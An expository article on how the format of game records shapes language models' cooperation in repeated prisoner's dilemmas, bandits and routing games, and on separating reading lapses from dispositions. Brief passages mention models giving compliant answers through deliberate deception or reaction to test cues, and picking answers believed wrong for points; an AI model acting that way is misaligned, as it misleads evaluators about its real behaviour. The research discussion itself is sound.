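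A language model with an 80-round window receives a defection from 79 rounds ago in the same detail as one from the previous round, so its memory does not naturally fade. It can still give recent rounds more weight, and the models tested with invented rounds seem to have done so. When Gemma was shown 40 invented rounds of cooperation followed by 40 real rounds, it cooperated about as little as it did with a fully real record.

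### Larger and newer models

None of these three studies tested the largest models of 2026, and their results don't suggest that size alone keeps a model cooperative. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated perfectly in the prisoner's dilemma, but its cooperation rate fell from 92.7% to 7.3% in the trust game. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated almost perfectly in three games, but its rate fell from 50.8% to 6.9% in the fourth.

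The preview of Gemini 3 Flash, the newest model in the three studies, cooperated with the opponent that always defects in 4.3% of the first 14 rounds and in none of the last six. That is close to the best possible play against such an opponent, so it doesn't show what the model would do with a partner willing to cooperate.

A frontier model may well make fewer errors when reading an 80-round record, which would help if such errors start the decline in cooperation. But if the model reads the record correctly and decides that its partner will never change, better reading won't restore cooperation, and a longer record may only make the model more certain.

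## How the history is written down

A prompt can describe 80 rounds of play by listing every move or by giving only the share of rounds in which each player cooperated. The summary is shorter and harder to misread, but it leaves out information that some strategies need.

### What a summary must keep

Suppose B has cooperated in 15 of 20 rounds, and the only history in A's prompt is the sentence "The opponent cooperated 75% of the time." That sentence fits 15,504 different sequences of moves by B. For example, B may have defected in the first five rounds and cooperated ever since, or cooperated for 15 rounds and then defected in the last five.

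Tit-for-tat requires A to cooperate in the first case and defect in the second, so A can't follow it from this summary. A's best guess is that B's last move was cooperation, which is right for three quarters of the possible sequences.

A player who assumes that B cooperates at some fixed rate, independently in each round, needs only the total counts to estimate that rate. If this player starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely and B cooperates in 15 of 20 rounds, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of (15 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 73%, whatever order the moves came in.

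| Player | Fact needed | Is the 75% sentence enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | B's last move | No |
| Grim trigger | Whether B has ever defected | Yes, because 75% is less than 100% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | A's own last move and its result | No |
| Estimates a fixed cooperation rate | How often B cooperated and defected | Yes |
| Watches for a change in B | B's moves in order, or at least a separate recent rate | No |
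| Checks whether B responds to A | How B moved after each of A's moves | No |

A summary's length is a poor guide to its usefulness. After 20 rounds, the summary "B's last move: Defect" leaves out 19 of them, but it contains all the information A needs to play tit-for-tat.

The last row of the table matters most for a player who wants to score well. Suppose A also defected in five of the 20 rounds. If B plays tit-for-tat, defecting forever would earn A about 1 point a round, compared with 3 for cooperating. If B cooperates 75% of the time whatever A does, defecting would earn A an average of 4 points a round, compared with 2.25 for cooperating. Both players' totals would look the same in the two cases. The difference could be made clear by a summary showing that B cooperated in all 14 rounds after A had cooperated and in none of the five after A had defected.

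Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLvE*, give a formal test of whether a shortened record keeps enough. They use regret, the number of points a player loses compared with always making the best choice. A record is "sufficient" if

lowest average regret with the short record − lowest average regret with the full record → 0

as the number of rounds grows without limit. Both terms refer to the best possible player, so a record can pass the test even if a real model plays badly from it. The test also ignores any fixed loss. A summary that costs 20 points early on can still be sufficient, although 20 points is a lot in a ten-round game.

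### Totals against full lists

The most direct tests comparing totals with full lists of past results use a simpler problem called a multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. The player repeatedly chooses one of several buttons, each with a fixed, unknown probability of giving a reward. After each press, the player sees only that button's result.

*DORA Explorer* (2026), a study of how to make models try more options, summarizes the history in its prompts as the number of presses and the average reward for each of five colored buttons. This leaves out the order of events, which does no harm here because the buttons never change and don't respond to the player.

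*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared such totals with a full list of past rounds. GPT-4 played 40 games with each version, choosing among five buttons for 200 rounds per game. The best button gave 1 point 60% of the time, and the others did so 40% of the time. Both prompts included a hint to explore and an instruction to reason before choosing.

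When the history was written as a full list, GPT-4 never pressed the best button during the second half of the game in 12% of games (about five). When the history was written as totals, this happened in 3% (about one). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

The totals did not raise GPT-4's score either. Its median score was 0.54 with totals and 0.65 with the list, on a scale where 0 is the expected result of pressing only inferior buttons and 1 is the expected result of pressing only the best one. GPT-4 spread its presses more evenly when it had totals, giving its least-used button about 6% of them instead of 2%. That lowers the score in a short game but makes the player less likely to abandon the best button permanently.

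The totals had a different effect in shorter games without the hint or written reasoning. GPT-4 pressed the button with the highest average so far in 99% of rounds with the totals, compared with 52% with the full list. With the list, it may have pressed other buttons because it couldn't work out the averages, not because it likes to experiment, since it followed the averages almost perfectly once they were printed. Following them didn't help it find the best button. It never pressed that button in the second half of six of ten games with totals and five of ten with the list.

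Nie and colleagues made the comparison with four models on 16 bandit tasks. They also tried a third format, which gives each button's average reward and a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has rarely pressed. A standard algorithm adds the two and presses the button with the highest sum. The table shows how often each version scored significantly higher than the other combinations of model and method.

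| Model | Full list | Presses and averages | Average and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 7.6% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 9B | 10.5% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.7% | 34.8% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.5% | 60.0% | 59.6% |

Totals helped three of the four models, and the strongest model gained the most. But the algorithm reached 90.6%. A model could have matched it by adding the two numbers in the last column and choosing the largest sum, so even Gemini 1.5 Pro was not making full use of the information it had. Even when the record includes the totals, a model may not act on them.

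Training can also reverse which format works better. After the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on games played by the algorithm, it reached 65.6% with full lists but only 28.3% with a shorter format. (The paper describes the shorter format as totals in one place and as ready-made numbers in another.) A model may therefore do best with the format that lets it use what it learned in training.

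These models are all several generations old, and bandit histories are easy to summarize as totals. For a prisoner's dilemma, the equivalent would be a table of how B responded in each situation, and the number of situations doubles with each earlier move the table includes. Krishnamurthy and colleagues make a similar point about bandits with many buttons or contexts. If each combination has come up only a few times, averaging hardly shortens the record.

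### With and without the model's own replies

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, tested eight formats for recording the history of a repeated game. Eighteen copies of GPT-4o acted as drivers and chose a route from an origin to a destination in each of 40 rounds. Each driver received 400 points per round, minus the cost of the trip.

Two of the routes each have one congested road and one clear road. On a congested road, each driver loses 10 points for every driver using it. On a clear road, each driver always loses 210. The third route uses both congested roads, joined by a bridge that takes no points. Even if all 18 drivers use a congested road, each loses only 180 points on it, so a driver who replaces the clear road with the bridge and the other congested road saves at least 30 points whatever the others do. In equilibrium, all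 18 drivers therefore take the bridge.

As in the prisoner's dilemma, this outcome is bad for the group. Each driver keeps 40 points but would keep 100 if nobody used the bridge and the drivers split evenly between the other two routes. Play that is closer to equilibrium in this game is therefore closer to the equivalent of mutual defection.

The researchers varied the record in three ways. It showed either only the driver's own choices or those choices and the number of drivers on each route. It gave either the points the driver had earned or the driver's regret, meaning how many more points the best route would have earned in that round. It was either a full transcript, with all the model's earlier replies, or what the researchers call a summary. The table shows the average number of drivers on the bridge.

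| Information in the record | Full transcript | "Summary" |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choices, own points | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Own choices, own points | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Everyone's choices, own regret | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Own choices, own regret | 17.52 | 17.71 |

In an earlier experiment with people, the average was 14.82. The paper defines the format codes O as "own choices only" and E as "everyone's choices", but an overview table in the paper uses O for the formats that include everyone. The table above follows the definitions because the sample prompts match them.

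In every row, more drivers reached the equilibrium route with the "summary". But any single row is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper gives a standard error of about 2.5 drivers for each figure in the first row, so the gap is about 1.7 standard errors of the difference.

The "summary" lists every round, with the driver's choice and the result, but leaves out the model's earlier replies, including its reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when a record loses facts about the game. It also changes two things at once, because the "summary" both removes those replies and collects the results in one chat message, while the transcript spreads them over many. A transcript with the old moves but without the old reasoning would help show which change matters.

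When drivers saw only their own choices and regret, the transcript did almost as well as the "summary" (17.52 against 17.71), even though it still contained their earlier replies. The old reasoning in those replies could plausibly do harm. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, some models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes remained in the prompt, and a driver's early replies may contain many mistakes. But the bridge always has zero regret, so this format makes the right choice obvious, and such clear feedback may be enough to outweigh the effect of a long and cluttered transcript.

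A driver who worked through the costs in the instructions could choose the bridge without any history. The differences between formats therefore show how well the record helped drivers who hadn't done this, as does the finding that drivers did better without information about the others. In a game where the best move depends on what the others did, hiding their moves could do much more harm.

Leaving the other player's moves out of the record would do less harm if the player could infer them. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a player who cooperated and got 0 points knows that the other player defected, so a record of one's own moves and points contains the whole history. But the model has to work out the other player's moves, which gives it another chance to make a mistake.

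Goodyear and colleagues also ran a version without the bridge, where the drivers should split evenly between the two routes. With full transcripts, only about 15% of drivers were on the less crowded route, compared with about 40% with the summary. Identical models with similar prompts can easily all leave a crowded route at once and crowd the other one.

For each format, the researchers read one driver's reply from the last round of a game. One driver with a full transcript predicted that many others would switch to the lower route to avoid congestion, then chose the lower route itself. This looks like an execution error, because the choice contradicts the driver's own reasoning. A single reply can't show how common such errors were.

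### Tables, prose and statistics

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, changed only the layout of the record. Two copies of the same model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The record was either a table or a series of sentences, with or without statistics such as each player's cooperation rate and total points. All four versions listed every round. Four models each played 30 games with each version.

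| Model | Largest change in cooperation between record formats | Largest change between persona formats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2 points | 75.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7 points | 77.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8 points | 36.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.0 points | 7.7 points |

Only GPT-5.2's change in the middle column is statistically significant. The model cooperated 6.2 points less when the record was written in sentences instead of a table. Adding statistics to both versions reduced the gap to 3.0 points.

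Gemini's change was more than twice as large but not statistically significant, probably because its cooperation varied a lot from game to game, so the experiment can't rule out a sizable effect.

The persona is a short description of the player, here a strategic one who looks for patterns to exploit. Rewriting it from a paragraph into a bulleted list with nearly the same content cut GPT-5.2's cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%. Putting it in a table left cooperation only 1.2 points below the paragraph version, so more structure doesn't consistently make GPT-5.2 less cooperative.

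The small changes in the middle column apply only to games between copies of the same model. Against four scripted opponents, adding statistics to the sentences changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation by an average of 11.4 points, compared with 2.3 against its own copy. The average ignores the direction of each change, so random variation inflates it somewhat. Still, a format that seems to have little effect against one opponent may have a larger effect against another.

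The results also come from short records. In the tenth round, a model has only nine earlier rounds to read, so printed statistics save it little work. Changing how many past rounds a model sees can have a far larger effect. In *The Memory Curse*, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation dropped by more than 70 points when the window grew from 2 rounds to 80.

Goodyear and colleagues found much larger differences than Ye and colleagues. Besides the longer games and the older model, a likely reason is that Goodyear and colleagues changed whether the model saw its own earlier words, while Ye and colleagues only rearranged the facts.

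Designers also choose the order in which rounds are listed. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), each agent meets many others, and the program keeps a separate record for each opponent with the newest round first, so an opponent's last two moves are in the first two entries. This order might avoid the difficulty that Zhang and colleagues found when models counted back from the end of a list, although their tests didn't use game records.

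### Notes that the model writes for itself

In all the formats so far, a program writes down the facts. An agent can also write its own notes and receive them in later prompts. The agent then decides what to keep, and any mistake in its notes becomes part of the record.

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had agents based on GPT-5.1 play repeated games of Avalon. In the usual five-player version, three good players try to complete missions while two evil players secretly sabotage them. After each game, the program reveals everyone's role. Each agent then assesses its own play and writes observations about the others. In the next game, it receives its last three self-assessments and all its observations.

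The agents used these notes. Ellawela counted 105 references to earlier games in the agents' discussions over a 50-game series with the same five players. In games 21 to 50, the two players with the highest number of positive descriptions joined approved teams 46% more often than the two with the lowest.

But the notes may have created reputations without any real difference between the players. All five ran on the same model, and the program assigned their roles at random. The agents described Charlie as "subtle" 38 times and Alice as "straightforward" 29 times. These labels could come from chance events in the first few games that later notes repeated, or from how often each player had been evil. The agents also wrote their descriptions after learning the roles. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after he had been good and never after he had been evil, which may reflect hindsight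 rather than how he played.

Some agents recognized the risk of relying on past games. In game 35, the agent playing Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player was evil this time.

The comparison group in this study had no memory of earlier games, so we can't tell from the results whether self-written notes work better or worse than the raw record. In any case, an impression such as "subtle" would be little use to a tit-for-tat player, who needs to know what B did last.

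Notes can also contain exact information. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent playing a bandit game keeps a belief about each button in words. Each belief starts as "Beta(1,1)", statistical notation for treating every payout rate as equally likely. One call to the model draws a plausible rate for each button from these beliefs, and another picks the button with the highest rate, which the model did with little difficulty. After 15 payouts and five failures, an exact update would give Beta(16,6), the belief behind the earlier 73% estimate.

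Whether notes reduce errors depends on the strategy. A grim trigger player that notes whether B has ever defected has to read only the newest move each round. This avoids rereading the whole record, which the player is more likely to misread as it grows.

However, unless the original record is still available, a player who relies on a false note can't correct it by rereading, the way a contrite tit-for-tat player could after misreading a move.

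Each time the model rewrites a note, it may drop or change something that was correct. If a fact has a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite, it has only about a 61% chance of surviving 50. A program can prevent this for the basic facts by recording the moves and totals itself.

A plan, by contrast, can't be recovered from a list of moves. For example, a model might play a seller that sets a price each week against the same rival. After the rival cuts its price, the model writes, "Match the cut for two weeks, then go back to $10." By the second week, the sales record shows only two low prices. Without the note, the model can't tell whether it is halfway through a short punishment or has started a price war, and it may choose a new strategy without realizing it already had one.

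The same can happen when an agent program automatically compresses a long conversation, usually by having the model summarize the older part. A bare list of moves is seldom long enough to need this. But if the model writes 500 words of reasoning in each round, a full transcript reaches 50,000 words by round 100. A summary such as "B has mostly cooperated, with a few defections" would be much shorter. A grim trigger player could still use it, but a tit-for-tat player would also need B's latest move, and a player in the middle of a two-round punishment would need its plan.

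## When a lapse looks like a disposition

A seller that loses its note about a two-week price cut may keep its prices low for months. Anyone who sees only the prices will probably call it aggressive, although it never chose a price war. Researchers run the same risk when they call a language model forgiving, vengeful or exploitative because of its moves. Their argument usually has this form:

1. The model made these moves.
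2. It understood the situation when it made them.
3. It was able to carry out the strategy it had chosen.
4. So the moves show how it tends to act in such situations.

Any of the three premises can fail, and the usual ways of scoring play don't reveal when one has.

### What each premise takes for granted

A record of the moves shows only how the model acts in the situations that arise during the game. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played short prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2 or against each other. In a statistical fit, tit-for-tat best described GPT-5.2's play. But when the players could chat, cooperation broke down in fewer than a third of the games against GPT-5.2. A game without defections can't distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger or always cooperating, because all three produce the same moves. The paper gives a similar warning about its human players.

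The games without chat provide more evidence, because cooperation broke down in 64.3% of them, almost always after the human defected first. GPT-5.2 then punished for 2.4 rounds on average, and in about 60% of cases it continued until the game ended. Even this may not distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, because both would have punished to the end if the human also kept defecting.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* tests whether a model understands its opponent. A reasoning model with 14 billion parameters played 250 games against five types of scripted opponent, and the researchers measured its guess of the opponent's type after each sentence of its reasoning. Against an opponent that moved at random, the model identified the type correctly only 26% of the time, yet gave the best move a probability of 87%. The best move was to defect, which the model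 tended to do whenever it was unsure, so a good move is weak evidence that a model understands its opponent.

Against tit-for-tat, the model ended almost half the rounds with the wrong belief about its opponent. As mutual defections piled up, it increasingly mistook its opponent for one that always defects, and defected in return. Its moves look hostile, but they may have been the right reply to the opponent it believed it faced. The model may still have read the game history correctly, because ten rounds of mutual defection look the same whether the opponent plays tit-for-tat or always defects.

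In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong belief, the model had held the right belief earlier in its reasoning. The paper calls this rash decision-making. But with only five types to choose from, a model that keeps changing its answer will often reach the right one by chance.

People often fail to play the best strategy even in very simple games. In the experiment by Duffy and colleagues, only 1% to 3% of the people who knew they were playing against a grim trigger computer played optimally in every game. With a human partner, their cooperation after triggering permanent defection would look like an attempt at reconciliation, but they knew this computer would keep defecting whatever they did.

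Researchers can also mistake deliberate choices for errors. Duffy and colleagues note that a 2019 study by Proto and co-authors counted any defection immediately after mutual cooperation as a mistake in carrying out a strategy. Their own participants seem to have defected on purpose at such moments, gambling that the game was about to end. In a wider version of this dispute in economics, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos emphasize attention and working memory in *Intelligence, Errors and Strategic Choices in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, whereas much of the earlier literature emphasized trust and altruism.

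Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models and gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she misunderstood the question. A single failure or success doesn't prove that a capacity is missing or present, and the same caution applies to dispositions.

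Even if all three premises hold, different dispositions can produce the same moves. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes this point about behavioral tests in general. A compliant answer may come from a stable value, a reaction to signs of a test, or deliberate deception.

### How errors get into the scores

Suppose a player means to cooperate in a share c of rounds and makes the opposite move by mistake with probability e. Its observed cooperation rate is

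c(1 − e) + (1 − c)e = c + e(1 − 2c)

With an error rate of e = 10%, a player that always means to cooperate does so in 90% of rounds, and one that always means to defect cooperates in 10%. Errors make both players' intentions look less extreme than they are.

In tests by Fontana and colleagues, GPT-3.5 settled at a cooperation rate of about 20% against an opponent that always defects. Mild generosity would produce that rate, but so would a player that always meant to defect and gave the wrong answer one time in five. At lower temperature settings, GPT-3.5's cooperation rose more abruptly as its opponents became more cooperative, so part of its apparent hesitancy came from random token sampling.

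The "nice" score, which is 1 for a player that is never the first to defect, is even more sensitive to errors. A player that never means to defect first but defects by mistake in 1% of rounds averages about 0.99 against an opponent that cooperates half the time, because the opponent almost always defects first. Over 100 rounds with an opponent that always cooperates, the same player averages 0.37, because a mistake in any round makes it the first to defect.

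The retaliation score measures how often a player immediately answers an unprovoked defection. A tit-for-tat player that overlooks one such defection in ten scores 0.9 instead of 1, which makes the oversight look like forgiveness.

### How strategy fitting treats errors

Economists often go further and estimate which named strategy a player follows. If they demanded a perfect match, one stray move could rule out every strategy on their list. They therefore assume that a player makes the move its strategy prescribes with probability 1 − ε and the other move with probability ε, which they call a tremble. The economist James Bland explains the method in a textbook chapter, *Application: Strategy Frequency Estimation*. If F of a player's T moves match a strategy, the likelihood of those moves under that strategy is

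(1 − ε)^F × ε^(T − F)

Small differences in F produce large differences in likelihood. With 100 rounds and ε = 5%, a strategy that matches 95 moves has a likelihood about 2.5 million times that of one that matches 90.

The formula uses only the number of matching moves, so it makes no difference when the mismatches happened or what the opponent had just done. That is correct if errors are independent and equally likely in every round. In practice, a "tremble" is any move that the listed strategy fails to predict. It could result from a misread record or a wrong word, or it could be a deliberate peace offer or part of an unlisted strategy.

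For data on people, assuming equal error rates may do little harm. Bland (2020), in *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method*, compared 60 versions of the method and selected one in which the spread of error rates depends on the strategy. But when he let error rates differ between players in the textbook example, the estimated share of each strategy hardly changed. He still assumed that each player had a single error rate for all its moves, which would be false for a language model whose errors become more common as its record grows.

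A hypothetical player faces an opponent that always defects for 100 rounds. The player cooperates in round 1, defects in rounds 2 to 50 and cooperates from round 51 on. This is a simplified version of what Llama 2 did with the full record.

| Strategy | Matching moves in rounds 1–50 | Matching moves in all 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 50 | 50 |
| Always defect | 49 | 49 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 51 |
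| Win-stay lose-shift | 2 | 3 |

After 50 rounds, the player appears to follow grim trigger without error. After 100 rounds, always cooperate fits best, matching one more move than the next-best strategy, even though the player defected in almost half the rounds. Its estimated error rate would be 49%, a warning that the label doesn't fit. Win-stay lose-shift fits worst because it would switch moves after every round against this opponent, and the player switched only twice.

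A slower drift comes without such a warning. Over 100 rounds, a player that makes no errors in the first 80 and five in the last 20 has the same 5% error rate as a player whose five errors are spread evenly. Over 200 rounds, the first player would probably do much worse.

When a player's errors depend on the opponent's move, the wrong strategy label can still fit the player's moves fairly well. Suppose a tit-for-tat player always recognizes cooperation but mistakes 60% of defections for cooperation. If its opponent defects at random in 20% of rounds, tit-for-tat mispredicts 12% of the player's moves, while always-cooperate mispredicts only 8%. The method would therefore label the player an unconditional cooperator with an 8% error rate.

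### Strategy labels for three models

Fontana and colleagues had language models play against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, then checked which strategy best fit each model's play. Grim trigger was the best fit for Llama 3 against every opponent. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the best fit was grim trigger against hostile opponents and "always cooperate" against those that cooperated more than 60% of the time.

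Llama 3's label is fairly convincing. The model cooperated almost 100% of the time with an opponent that never defected and less than 30% of the time with every other opponent. It could hardly have cooperated so steadily with the first opponent if it had often seen defections that weren't there. But an unbroken record of cooperation is the easiest kind to read, so this result is weak evidence of how accurately the model reads mixed records.

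Against an opponent that cooperates half the time, a grim trigger player cooperates in only two rounds on average before it defects forever, so only those few moves distinguish it from a player that always defects. Fontana and colleagues contrast the models' initial trust with people's tendency to defect throughout in hostile conditions. They ran 100 games per condition, so the models' early cooperation is unlikely to be a fluke. It may still reflect a habit of answering "Cooperate" when the record is empty, rather than trust.

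Overlooked defections seem unlikely to explain why the label for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 changed to always cooperate, given the totals in the prompt and the models' scores on the comprehension questions. As in the tit-for-tat example, a model would have to overlook a large share of the defections.

The ten-round window could account for some of the change. Suppose a model defects whenever it can see that the opponent has defected. If the opponent cooperates 90% of the time, the last ten rounds contain no defection in 35% of cases, so the model would cooperate that often, while a true grim trigger player would still be defecting. If the opponent cooperates 70% of the time, this happens in only 3% of cases, too few to explain a change that begins near 60%. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 probably tolerated some defections they could see. We can't tell from the label whether they were generous or gave the record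 little weight.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses trained classifiers to recognize strategies and presents the results as the models' "inherent strategic preferences". The most common label for Llama 3.1 405B was win-stay lose-shift, at 46.5%. The paper compares how well the classifiers work with and without 5% noise, but a classifier that works well with 5% noise may still mislabel a player that makes most of its errors after defections.

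### Misreading or forgiving?

Suppose one player follows tit-for-tat but misreads 10% of its opponent's moves. Another reads everything correctly and chooses to forgive 10% of defections.

| | After the opponent defects | After the opponent cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **Misreads 10% of moves** | Cooperates 10% of the time | Defects 10% of the time |
| **Forgives 10% of defections** | Cooperates 10% of the time | Never defects |

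Against an opponent that always defects, both players cooperate in the first round and then at random in 10% of later rounds, so you could not tell them apart even after a million rounds.

We can quickly tell whether a player is forgiving or misreading by matching it with an opponent that always cooperates. The forgiving player never defects against this opponent, while the misreading player has only a 0.9^50 ≈ 0.5% chance of going 50 rounds without defecting. If we thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand, 50 rounds without a defection would make forgiveness about 194 times as likely as misreading. A single defection would rule out the forgiving player as described.

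This calculation assumes that the misreading rate is the same against both opponents. But if the model errs in only 1% of rounds when every line of the record is "Cooperate", it has a 61% chance of playing 50 rounds without an error, and the same evidence favors the forgiveness explanation by less than two to one. In the extreme case, the model misreads 10% of defections but never misreads cooperation. Its play is then identical to the forgiving player's against every opponent, so the two can't be distinguished by their moves alone.

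Knowing whether a model has a random-number tool can still make one explanation more likely. When Foster gave six models such a tool, they followed stated probabilities about as closely as chance allows, so a model with one could well forgive one defection in ten on purpose. If a model without the tool cooperates after 10% of defections, it is much less likely to be doing so on purpose, and we should look first for misreadings, randomness in token sampling, or something different about those rounds.

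### Was Llama 2 being kind?

Llama 2 went back to cooperating with a constant defector when its prompt included the full game record, but not when it included only the last ten rounds. The most likely explanation seems to be the one Fontana and colleagues suggest, that the model combines a bias toward cooperation with poor use of long prompts. With the bias alone, it should have cooperated when given the short record too. A model that can't use a long record has to fall back on some default, and it will cooperate only if that default is cooperation.

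"Poor use" probably means that Llama 2 had the information but gave it too little weight. The prompt ended with totals, which after 60 rounds would have shown that the opponent had cooperated 0 times and defected 60 times, and Llama 2 was nearly perfect at reporting such totals in the comprehension test. That would not be a reading error, and it isn't clearly an execution error either, since nobody had told Llama 2 to defect. Llama 2 had to give its move before its reason, so the written reason could not have guided the move.

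Fontana and colleagues treated the return to cooperation as a fault. They called defection "the only logical strategy" against this opponent and chose the ten-round window accordingly. That is reasonable for a player prompted to collect points. But they then used this window to measure how cooperative the models are by nature, after rejecting the setting in which Llama 2 returned to cooperation. If kindness partly caused that return, rejecting the setting removed some of the cooperativeness they wanted to measure.

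### The case for counting the effect of the record

*The Memory Curse* supports the opposite approach. Its models cooperated more when the researchers replaced old defections in the record with invented cooperation, without changing the number of rounds. The paper attributes the collapse of cooperation to a "behavioral susceptibility" to what the record contains, not to a limit on how much text a model can process.

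The models' written reasoning gives this view some support. With 80 rounds of history, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B were among the models that still cooperated at a high rate while mentioning defection in up to about 90% of their reasoning texts. According to the paper, the models that collapsed also noticed the defections but lacked the forward-looking reasoning to override them. If so, the models differ in how they respond to the same facts, which is what we mean by a disposition. However, a mention of defection is only weak evidence that a model has read its record correctly, because the model may just be considering defecting itself.

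Dispositions normally depend on circumstances. If a person forgives one slight but turns bitter over a list of eighty, we would consider both reactions part of that person's temperament. Agents that negotiate prices or share work for months will also have long records, so a model that is friendly only when it sees two rounds may not be friendly in those settings.

People who deal with a language-model agent may not care why it defects. If it misreads long records in the same way every time, that error predicts its behavior as well as a grudge would. A definition that excludes every lapse could describe an ideal model that no one actually interacts with.

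### Predicting play and attributing a trait

Much of this case is right, because the record is part of the situation and a disposition can depend on it. If a model reads 80 rounds correctly and gives up on its partner, then it tends to give up after such a history. But *The Memory Curse* leaves open whether its models read their records correctly, and swapping the records' contents can't show whether they did.

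A model that reliably misreads the game history is a harder case. It helps to distinguish a prediction, such as "with this prompt and a record like this one, the model will defect in about 80% of rounds," from a claim about a stable trait, such as "the model is unforgiving." To support the prediction, we only need enough games in the same setup, whether or not lapses caused some of the moves. If the model has the trait, it should also be unforgiving when the same strategic situation is presented in a different form.

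Suppose a company's pricing agent fails to match one in ten of a rival's price cuts because it overlooks them in a long sales log. The managers call the agent patient and rely on it to avoid price wars. Then someone adds a column that flags every cut, and the agent starts to match them all. The managers had correctly predicted how often the agent would match cuts when it used the old log, but they were wrong about its patience, and they find this out during a price war.

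Researchers who evaluate AI systems outside games have begun to separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) rates each test item on 18 kinds of ability and also measures four propensities, such as the tendency to answer confidently without the necessary knowledge. It then tests whether the propensities help predict a model's performance once the abilities are known. A model can fail an item because it lacks the correct answer or because it withholds it.

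*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) uses a baseline for this purpose. The researchers turn multiple-choice questions into an exam that shows how many points each option earns, and on some questions an answer the model believes is wrong earns the most points. The model might pick that answer for the points or might have picked it anyway, so the researchers also record how often it picks it when the points are removed.

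*Functional Emotion Without Character* proposes disturbing a system for a while, then stopping to see whether it returns to appropriate behavior by itself, as a system with a real disposition should. This works less well in repeated games. A grim trigger player never returns to cooperation after a defection, however stable its disposition, and a model that sees only the last ten rounds may return simply because the old defections have dropped out of its record.

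Researchers also disagree about whether language models have stable traits. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) finds that models that are more cautious than others in navigation remain so in medical triage and finance, and treats this as a general attitude to risk. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) is more skeptical, but it warns against concluding too early that models have no stable dispositions, because the tests may not suit them. Questionnaires for people include items such as "I like to go to parties".

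Asking a model whether it is forgiving is unlikely to show whether it behaves that way. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) notes that the dispositions a model claims may not carry over to its behavior, so it tests 25 models on 2,300 scenarios in which they must favor one of two actions.

Consistent behavior across settings is better evidence of a disposition, but it doesn't rule out a lapse, because a model can make the same mistake in every setting. A model that undercounts defections could look forgiving in a prisoner's dilemma, a price war and a loan negotiation, and rank as the most forgiving model in all three.

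## Experiments that separate lapses from choices

Most experiments that separate lapses from choices remove one possible source of error, change as little else as they can, and check whether the model still plays the same way. For example, a model may look forgiving because it undercounts defections. Giving it the correct count should then make it less forgiving, but should make little difference if it forgives on purpose.

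### Asking the model what it knows

Researchers can question the model about the game history in the same round that it has to move. They do this in a separate call, using the same prompt but replacing the request for a move with the question. They keep the answer out of the game because it would remind the model of the fact and might change its play.

Fontana and colleagues used such questions to improve their prompt. To explain a model's moves, we also need to compare its play after right and wrong answers. Suppose a model cooperates in 30% of the rounds after B defects. In three quarters of these rounds, it reports B's last move correctly and cooperates 10% of the time. In the other quarter, it reports that B cooperated, and it cooperates 90% of the time. The overall rate is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%, but only 7.5 of those 30 percentage points come from rounds in which the model correctly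 reported B's defection. If it cooperated 30% of the time after both right and wrong answers, misreading B's last move wouldn't explain its cooperation.

Wrong answers may be most common late in the game, when play may have changed for other reasons, so it's best to compare rounds from the same stage.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used separate calls to question players in a game where they pay into a common fund and risk losing the rest of their money if the fund falls short. The researchers questioned one player in rounds 1, 5 and 10 of 150 games, and all 3,600 answers about the rules were correct. When asked at a 10% risk of loss whether paying nothing would earn them more, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna correctly said yes in 97% of their answers in rounds 1 and 5. Yet the same players paid an average total of 20.1 at a 10% risk and 20.3 at a 90% risk.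 Misunderstanding the incentives therefore doesn't explain why their payments barely changed with the risk.

Qwen3-235B's answer at every risk level was that paying nothing earns more, which was correct only a third of the time. If its payments did not vary with the risk, this mistake about payoffs could be the reason.

When we ask a model "What did B play in the last round?", a wrong answer is stronger evidence of a lapse than a right answer is of a choice. The question directs the model to that round, which it may not attend to when we ask only for a move.

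### Stating the facts

A program can also compute facts such as the current round, B's last move, how often each player has defected and both players' totals, and include them in the prompt. Moves caused by counting errors should then become rarer.

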